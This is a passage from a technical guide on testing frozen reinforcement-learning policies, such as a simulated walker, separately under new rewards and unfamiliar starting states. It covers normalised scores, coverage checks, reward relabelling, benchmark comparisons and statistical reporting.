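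The tester should run the same frozen weights in all four cells. Some training code keeps updating the averages it uses to normalise inputs even during evaluation, so the tester has to freeze those too. The tester should also switch off Walker2d's usual stopping rule in every cell, including the familiar ones. That rule ends an episode once the torso drops too low or tilts too far, so a walker that starts on its back would fail at once, whatever it had learned.

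Raw returns still aren't comparable between cells. Walking at 2 metres per second may earn less than walking at 1.5 even when a policy does it perfectly, and getting up off the floor costs every policy some reward. The remedy is to train a reference policy for each cell and scale the tested policy's return $J_\pi$ by

$$z = \frac{J_\pi - J_{\text{random}}}{J_{\text{reference}} - J_{\text{random}}},$$

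with all three returns measured in the same cell. A random policy then scores 0 and the reference scores 1, so $1-z$ is the regret as a fraction of the distance between them. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ODRL*, a benchmark for transfer between different physics, use this formula multiplied by 100 and publish the random and expert returns for every task.

The scale also removes reward changes that don't matter, because neither positive scaling nor potential-based shaping changes $z$.

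An undertrained reference inflates the score. If a random policy earns 50, the tested policy 400 and a good reference 800, the score is 0.47. With an undertrained reference that earns only 600, the score rises to 0.64. A score well above 1 is a sure sign of this problem, but a moderately weak reference doesn't raise the score that far, so the learning curves of all four references should be flat by the end of training. The score is also sensitive to small errors in cells where the reference barely beats a random policy. If the two are only 100 points apart, an error of 20 points in the tested policy's return moves the score by 0.2.

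### An invented example

The scores below are made up to show the arithmetic.

| | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar states | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Unfamiliar states | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The unfamiliar states alone lower the score by 0.35, and the new reward alone lowers it by 0.25. If these losses added up, the policy would score $0.95 - 0.35 - 0.25 = 0.35$ with both changes. It scores 0.20, so the remaining 0.15 is an interaction, a loss that appears only when the two changes occur together. Testing only the old conditions and the combined change would have shown a total loss of 0.75, but not how much of it came from each change or from their interaction.

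The size of the interaction depends on the assumption that losses add. The policy keeps 63% of its score in unfamiliar states and 74% with the new reward. If these fractions multiplied instead, the expected combined score would be 0.44 and the shortfall 0.24. Neither assumption is right for every task, so it is worth publishing all four scores, not just the interaction.

Large separate losses can also produce a false interaction, which milder changes avoid. If the single changes had left scores of 0.40 and 0.30, adding the two losses would give a predicted score of −0.25 for both changes together. A walker that lies on the floor might score about 0, so the combined result would look 0.25 better than predicted even though the policy had failed completely.

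### A new reward without new states

The cell with the new reward and familiar states is the hardest to set up, because only the starting states are sure to be familiar. A good policy for the new reward may soon move into states that training never covered. The 0.25 loss in the example would then include the effect of this induced state shift.

To check for this, the tester can run the new reward's reference policy from the familiar start and compare the states and actions it produces with the training data. The comparison covers only the robot's physical state and torques, not the target speed.

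1. Divide each variable by its standard deviation in the training data, so that radians and metres per second count equally.
2. For each state-action pair from the reference policy, find the distance to the nearest pair in the training data.
3. Do the same for some training episodes left out of the data, and note the distance that 95% of their pairs stay below.
4. Count how many of the reference policy's pairs exceed that distance.

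About 5% of the left-out pairs exceed the limit by construction. If 6% of the reference's pairs exceed it, the new behaviour probably lies within coverage, but if 40% do, the tester should choose another reward. Step 3 has to leave out whole episodes because consecutive time steps are almost identical and would make every distance tiny.

The overall percentage of pairs outside coverage can be misleading. If only 3% are outside but all of them occur as the foot pushes off, every stride depends on them. Two pairs may also be a small distance apart but differ in an important way, such as whether the foot touches the floor or hovers just above it. PPO discards its data after each update, so a pose that appears only in early logs may have little influence on the final network. Later data should therefore be weighted more heavily.

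A classifier offers another check. The tester trains it on equal numbers of pairs from the reference and from the training data, to predict which source each pair came from. If it gives a pair probability $p$ of coming from the reference, then

$$\frac{p}{1-p}$$

estimates how many times more often the reference visits that pair than training did. This is a local version of the ratio $C$ from the earlier bounds. At $p = 0.8$ the ratio is 4. But high accuracy alone doesn't mean poor coverage. If training was spread evenly over ten distinct gaits and the reference uses only one of them, the ratio for its pairs is 10 and $p$ is 0.91, even though the data contain plenty of that gait.

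### Relabelling the same recordings

A broad dataset makes it much easier to test a change in reward without a change in states. A reward function assigns a number to each combination of state, action and next state, so the tester can compute both the old and the new reward for every recorded transition. The two resulting versions of the dataset contain the same transitions and differ only in their rewards.

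The zero-shot methods described earlier, such as the one in *TD-JEPA*, rely on this property. The tester can choose a new reward after seeing which states the recordings contain.

Relabelling also provides a second reference policy, trained only on the recordings with their new labels. Suppose this policy scores 0.90 in the cell where the frozen policy scores 0.70. The recordings contain enough experience to reach at least 0.90, so missing experience can't explain the gap of 0.20. The remaining gap of 0.10 to the ordinary reference could come from missing experience or from the difficulty of learning from fixed data.

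Relabelling a narrow dataset with a new reward doesn't add movements to it. If the walker never went faster than 1 metre per second in the recordings, it won't learn to walk at 2 from new labels. The recordings must also include every variable that the new reward uses. For example, a penalty on hard landings requires contact forces.

For methods that fit the reward with learned features, the tester should also compare the fitted reward with the true one on the states the reference visits. A poor fit there is a failure to represent the reward, and it can occur even if the fit is good on average over the recordings. TD-JEPA makes this failure easier to isolate because it uses one encoder to represent rewards and another to represent the policy's input states. *TD-JEPA* gives the example of a robot in a building, whose policy needs joint positions and velocities, while its task may depend on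 how the rooms connect.

### Unfamiliar states where the task is still possible

To test for state-space shift, the tester resets the simulator to states held out of training. Random joint angles may be physically impossible, so it is safer to collect candidate states by letting the walker fall, roll and settle, much as Explore-Go collects starting states for training. The tester saves the full simulator state for each candidate, including velocities, and uses the distance check to discard those too close to the training data.

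Broad exploratory data may already contain the starting states that are meant to be unfamiliar. If the data includes the walker lying on its back, the tester has to remove those transitions before training for that start to count as unfamiliar. The tester then has to check again that the data covers the new reward's reference, which may depend on some of the removed transitions.

The task must also be possible from every start state used in the test. A walker with its foot trapped under its torso might be stuck for good, in which case every policy gets the same low return and the test can't show what the tested policy learned. One solution is to train a reference policy from many of the candidate starts and keep only those from which it eventually walks at both target speeds. If it succeeds from 430 of 500, the four-cell test should use those 430 for both rewards. The report should mention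 the 70 excluded starts, because some may have been difficult rather than impossible.

Long episodes can hide a failure to recover quickly. If the reference policy gets up in 100 steps and the tested policy needs 200, their returns over 1,000 steps will differ by roughly a tenth. Over the first 200 steps, however, the reference walks for half the time and the tested policy doesn't walk at all. Reporting returns for both windows keeps a slow recovery from being mistaken for a small error.

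A policy with memory needs one more control, because a reset usually clears the memory, whereas after a fall during an episode the memory still holds information from before the fall. The tester could knock the walker down with a scripted push in some episodes, then compare these with episodes that start from a reset to the same resting pose.

### Comparing actions without running the policy

Scores from complete episodes mix the policy's first mistake with everything that follows from it. A more direct test is to show the tested policy and a reference policy the same list of states and record the action each would take. The test doesn't carry out these actions, so the two policies can't drift into different states.

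The point on a line illustrates this comparison. Its policy follows the best rule within 1 of zero and always moves the point 0.618 towards zero from further away. When the weight on effort rises from 1 to 10, the policy has no input that signals the change.

| Position | Effort weight | Policy's move | Best move | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.309 | −0.309 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 10 | −0.309 | −0.135 | 0.174 |
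| 5 | 1 | −0.618 | −3.090 | 2.472 |
| 5 | 10 | −0.618 | −1.351 | 0.733 |

If an error at position 0.5 appears only with the new reward weight, it must come from the reward change, because that position was common in training. An error at position 5 with the old weight must come from the unfamiliar state. When both the weight and the position change, the error at position 5 is smaller than with the old weight because the new reward favours shorter moves.

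For a walker, different torques aren't necessarily worse torques. It might start with its left foot where the reference starts with its right, and both could walk equally well. A better measure is the action error defined earlier, the return lost by taking one action and acting optimally afterwards. The reference's estimate of future return, $Q$, gives an approximation:

$$\hat\Delta(s) = Q_{\text{ref}}(s, a_{\text{ref}}) - Q_{\text{ref}}(s, a_\pi).$$

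This measure is only as reliable as $Q_{\text{ref}}$. If the reference rarely tried the tested policy's action, its estimate for that action may be wrong. If the simulator can be reset to the state, the tester can take the tested policy's action once, let the reference finish the episode and measure the actual loss. This is slower but doesn't depend on an estimated value, so it is a good check on a sample of states.

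The choice of states also matters. The test can use states from the reference's episodes to check whether the tested policy could follow a good path, and states from the tested policy's own episodes to find where it went wrong. A policy might match the reference on every state of a normal stride and still be unable to correct a stumble.

### Telling the policy about the new reward, or not

The second diagnostic scores the same policy under the new reward twice, once with its target-speed input changed to 2 and once with the input left at 1.5. With the input at 1.5, the policy behaves exactly as it did under the old reward, so the tester can rescore the existing recordings instead of running it again.

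Suppose the policy scores 0.45 from a standing start without being told the new target, and 0.70 when it is told (these figures are also invented). The policy clearly uses the new target, but it closes less than half the gap to the reference. If it had scored 0.45 in both cases, it would not have been using the new target. A score below 0.45 when told the target would mean that the new input hurt performance, which can happen if that input never varied during training.

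This comparison also shows whether the new reward requires different behaviour. If the uninformed version scores 0.95, the old behaviour is nearly good enough for the new reward, so a high score from the informed version is weak evidence that it adapted.

In the example, the informed policy scored 0.20 when the walker started on the floor. If the uninformed version scored 0.18 from the same start, knowing the target speed would add only 0.02 to the score, compared with 0.25 from a standing start. A likely reason would be that the walker seldom got up, and it can't use the target speed while it is on its back. The tester could confirm this by looking at the episodes in which it did get up.

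An uninformed policy with a target input isn't quite the same as a policy that never had one. Training a separate network without the input shows whether adding it reduced performance under the old reward. The informed policy can also fail by pursuing some other goal, so the test should also score its failed episodes under suspected proxy goals.

### Making the two changes equally severe

A fair comparison of the two failures needs changes of equal severity. The example policy lost more from unfamiliar states than from the new reward, but this doesn't show that it copes worse with unfamiliar states in general. It might have lost 0.10 instead of 0.35 from a start on its side, and 0.60 from a target of 4 metres per second.

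The tester can match the two changes by regret, choosing a reference policy, such as one trained in the standard way with no reward input, and adjusting both changes until its regret is 0.30 under each. If another policy then has a regret of 0.10 under the new reward and 0.25 in the new states, its advantage over the reference policy is greater for the reward change. This result holds only relative to that reference policy. A different network might generalise differently to lying poses, and the same two changes would no longer match. Using the tested policy as its own reference would be worse, because matching would make its two regrets equal by definition.

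An optimal policy can't be used to match the severity of the two shifts, because it has no regret from a new starting state, however unusual the pose, but can have a lot under a new reward. Any match based on regret therefore depends on how a particular imperfect policy happens to fail.

Reward distances avoid this dependence on a policy. Gleave and colleagues call theirs EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. After removing potential-based shaping from both rewards, it converts their correlation $\rho$ over a chosen set of transitions into

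$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

A correlation of 0.5 gives a distance of 0.5, and a negated reward is at distance 1. A tester could use this distance to rank several new rewards before training anything. But the distance depends on the chosen transitions and doesn't reflect whether the robot can reach the states where the rewards differ. As the earlier example of random jumps showed, a large distance may come with no regret.

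EPIC also can't match the size of a reward change to the size of a change in starting state, because changing the start leaves the reward function the same and the EPIC distance is zero. The distance between two sets of starting poses can be measured in scaled joint angles, but there is no rule for converting that into, say, an EPIC distance of 0.3. Testing three or four levels of each change and plotting the scores is more informative. A policy that scores well until the walker starts fully on its back and then fails has a different weakness from one whose score drops a little with every degree of tilt, even if both average 0.60.

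### Why the HalfCheetah noise results don't rank the shifts

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) appears to offer a ready-made comparison in the HalfCheetah results mentioned earlier. The table shows those figures as Wibowo and colleagues list them, along with a second noise level. Noise levels are given as standard deviations. Without noise, PPO returned 5,751.

| Noise in | Stage with noise | Return, noise 0.10 | Return, noise 0.15 |
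|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | Test only | 901 | 616 |
| Actions | Test only | 3,790 | 3,072 |
| Rewards | Training only | 6,812 | 6,351 |

Observation noise of 0.10 cut the return by 84%, and reward noise of the same size raised it by 18%. The observation noise was added when running a policy trained without noise, whereas the reward noise was added while training a different policy, which then ran in the ordinary environment. The experiments therefore don't test whether policies tolerate changes in reward far better than changes in state. As Wibowo and colleagues point out, the reward result doesn't measure how a fixed policy responds to a disturbed reward.

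Running the missing experiment would be pointless because a frozen PPO policy doesn't take the reward as input, so noise in the reward can't affect its movements. HalfCheetah episodes last 1,000 steps, and independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 per step adds up to a standard deviation of only $0.10\times\sqrt{1000} \approx 3.2$ over the episode, so the noisy return would be within a few points of 5,751.

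This noise also doesn't give the robot a new objective, because it averages zero. Gu and colleagues treat it as a fault in the feedback. The agent learns from the disturbed reward, but the goal is still the highest return under the true reward. Their framework also allows the reward function itself to change, as part of the environment, but the HalfCheetah figures don't come from such a change.

The observation result tests observation shift, not unfamiliar states, because the cheetah starts normally but its sensors are wrong. It may later reach unfamiliar poses, but the sensors are still wrong there, so the figure of 901 doesn't show how well it would recover with accurate readings.

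Adding noise at a level of 0.10 to both the state and the reward doesn't make the two changes comparable. For a joint angle in radians, 0.10 is an error of nearly 6 degrees, and similar errors affect every input at every step. The reward averages about 5.75 per step, so 0.10 is less than 2% of that. PPO's settings in these experiments also rescale rewards during training, which changes the effective size of the reward noise.

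Even the gain of 1,061 points should be treated with caution, because Gu and colleagues used only three random seeds for each single-agent method. They suggest that training with disturbances may improve results in an undisturbed test. This is plausible, since noise can lead to more varied behaviour during training, but three lucky runs could produce the same gain. In their multi-agent version of HalfCheetah, where two agents control different joints, disturbances to the observed states, actions or rewards during training lowered performance.

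A proper comparison would need a cheetah policy that takes a target speed as input. Without altering the sensors, the tester would first give the policy a new target speed from its usual starting pose, then the usual target speed from an unfamiliar pose.

### Measuring what happens after the change

The four-cell test measures a frozen policy. For policies that keep learning, Wibowo and colleagues separate the immediate effect of a change from the recovery. They first scale performance $M_t$, such as a success rate or return, between fixed bounds:

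$$Z_t = \frac{M_t-M_{\text{low}}}{M_{\text{high}}-M_{\text{low}}}.$$

The immediate impact is the difference between the last measurement before the change and the first one after it, before any learning from the new conditions:

$$\Delta_{\text{shift}} = Z_{t_{\text{shift}}+1} - Z_{t_{\text{shift}}}.$$

This is close to a zero-shot test, provided each measurement covers enough new episodes. In their Gridworld experiments, the first measurement after the change included only one new episode, because of the 50-episode averaging described earlier. Pausing learning and running separate batches of test episodes before and after the change would solve this.

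Their shift adaptation score (SAS) summarises the recovery:

$$\text{SAS} = \frac{\sqrt{Z_{\text{final}}\,Z_{\text{end}}}}{1+\dfrac{T_{\text{rec}}}{H_{\text{post}}}\,(1-\Delta_{\text{rec}})(1-Z_{\text{end}})}.$$

$Z_{\text{end}}$ is the performance at the end of the test window and $H_{\text{post}}$ the window's length. $T_{\text{rec}}$ is the time the policy takes to reach a chosen target after its lowest point, or the whole window if it never does. It is zero if the policy needed no recovery. $\Delta_{\text{rec}}$ is the improvement from the lowest point to the end. The remaining term combines the average performance before and after the change, $Z_{\text{pre}}$ and $Z_{\text{post}}$:

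$$Z_{\text{final}} = Z_{\text{post}} + \frac{1-Z_{\text{post}}}{2-Z_{\text{post}}}\,(Z_{\text{pre}}-Z_{\text{post}}).$$

When DQN had to start from a new side of the grid, its average success fell from 0.958 to 0.553. The formula pulls the second figure part of the way back towards the first, to 0.678. Success ended at 0.484, which was 0.192 above its lowest point, and the average recovery time was 131.2 of 150 episodes. These values give

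$$\frac{\sqrt{0.678\times0.484}}{1+0.875\times0.808\times0.516} \approx 0.42.$$

Wibowo and colleagues report 0.449, because they calculate the score for each of the five runs and then average.

The SAS can give a higher score to the learner that lost more performance, because it includes a bonus for performance before the change. For example, two learners might perform identically after a change, with both averaging 0.5, falling as low as 0.4, ending at 0.5 and never reaching the target of 0.9. If the first averaged 0.9 before the change and the second 0.6, the first scores 0.39 and the second 0.36, even though the first learner's average fell by 0.4 and the second's by only 0.1. The score should therefore always appear with its components, as Wibowo and colleagues also recommend.

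Normalizing returns with fixed bounds can make a change in reward look like a change in behavior. With bounds of 0 and 1,000, halving every reward would lower a return of 800 to 400 and produce an immediate impact of −0.4, even though the robot moved the same way. Using success rates avoids this problem in Gridworld. For a walker, the returns of a random policy and a reference policy in each test cell make better bounds. The score also depends on the window and recovery target, and for a frozen policy its recovery terms would measure only random variation between episodes.

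### What existing benchmarks can change alone

A benchmark does not have to include the crossed test, as long as it lets the tester change one thing at a time. The six benchmarks below differ a lot in how far they allow this. Lyu and colleagues describe CARL as a collection of environments in which features such as the reward or the physics can change from one episode to the next.

| Benchmark | What a tester can vary alone | Main difficulty for the crossed test |
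|---|---|---|
| Robust-Gymnasium | Noise in observed states, observed rewards or actions; physics or body shape in some tasks | Reward noise doesn't set a new objective |
| RL-ViGen | Colours or camera view in some tasks; road layout in driving | No new rewards in the reanalysed results, and several conditions combine changes |
| CARL | Reward or physics, depending on the environment | No single environment offers every kind of change |
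| ODRL | Friction, gravity, joint range, body size or maze layout | The reward stays fixed |
| OGBench | The goal, and so the reward | Standard tasks pair each goal with a starting state |
| DeepMind Control | The reward, on the same body | Held-out starting states need custom resets |

DeepMind Control is the most convenient base for the walker test, because its stand, walk and run rewards all apply to the same body and its simulator can load saved states. Its walker normally starts at random joint angles and a random tilt, so the tester has to restrict the training starts. Otherwise, a walker on its back won't be in an unfamiliar state.

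In OGBench, the tester should move the goal while keeping the start fixed, then move the start while keeping the goal fixed, because the standard tasks could change both at once. Every task is about reaching a goal, so the suite can't be used to test how a policy would follow a reward for moving at a certain speed.

RL-ViGen's robot-arm tests show how changing several conditions at once makes a drop in performance hard to explain. The easy condition changes only the background, the medium one adds moving lights and a new arm colour, and the hard one adds a video background. PIE-G's return fell from 305 on easy to 175 on medium and 142 on hard. The drop from easy to medium could come from the lights, the arm colour or both. Another test swaps in a different arm, which changes both the appearance of the scene and the movement that each command produces. All seven methods' scores fell by about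 75% to 84% in that test, but because both things changed together, the result doesn't show which was harder to handle.

ODRL covers only changes in physics, but it grades their severity. Friction and gravity can be 0.1, 0.5, 2 or 5 times their normal values, and the hand tasks reduce the joint range of the thumb and index finger to a half, a quarter or an eighth. The standard protocol gives the learner a small amount of data from the new environment, so a tester interested in zero-shot performance would have to withhold it.

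Its maze tasks are harder to classify. The walls move while the start and goal stay in place, which Lyu and colleagues call a dynamics shift. Wibowo and colleagues would count a layout fixed at reset as part of the initial state. For the test, it matters whether the policy can observe the walls. If it can't, the same input and action may lead forwards in one maze and into a wall in another, which is a change in dynamics relative to what the policy observes.

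In Robust-Gymnasium's arm tasks, the distance to a table can change while everything else stays the same, which comes close to a state-space shift. But in the door experiment that Gu and colleagues report, the distance to the door changes together with the height of its handle, and in the lifting experiment the object's position changes together with its colour. We therefore can't use those results to separate the effect of an unfamiliar reach from that of an unfamiliar combination of features.

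### Seeds, intervals and a reporting checklist

Running one policy for 1,000 episodes gives a precise estimate of that policy's performance, but not of the training method's, because another random seed may produce a different gait with a different weakness. The sample size is therefore the number of training runs, and the tester should evaluate the policy from every run in all four cells.

Each run then has its own interaction, the combined score minus the score that addition predicts. Averaging these values removes differences that affect all cells equally, such as one run being slightly better everywhere. Suppose they average −0.15 with a standard deviation of 0.12. The usual 95% confidence interval, based on the $t$ distribution, is

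| Training runs | Interval for the interaction |
|---|---|
| 3 | −0.45 to 0.15 |
| 5 | −0.30 to 0.00 |
| 10 | −0.24 to −0.06 |

With three runs, the interaction could easily be zero or positive. Five runs are barely enough to determine its sign, and with ten, its largest plausible size is still four times its smallest. Estimating an interaction as precisely as a single loss takes more runs because the interaction combines four scores instead of two. It takes twice as many if the errors in all cells are independent and equally large.

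These intervals treat the references as exact. If one reference is too weak, every run's score in that cell is too high, and more runs of the tested policy won't reveal the error. Repeating the reference training and resampling both sets of runs gives an interval that includes uncertainty in the references. Claims that go beyond the tested rewards and starting states also require several new rewards and several groups of starting states, since ten runs at 2 metres per second are still evidence about only one new speed.

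A report of the results should include:

- the old and new reward functions, and exactly what the policy received about each
- the training and test starting states, how the tester chose them, and how many candidates were unsolvable
- confirmation that physics, sensors, stopping rules and network weights stayed the same
- coverage of the new reward's reference behaviour, for actions as well as states
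- raw returns and scaled scores in all four cells, with the random and reference returns
- the score of the policy without the new reward description
- action errors on a fixed list of familiar and unfamiliar states
- the severity levels tested and the yardstick used to match them
- the number of training runs, the number of episodes per run, and confidence intervals for both losses and the interaction
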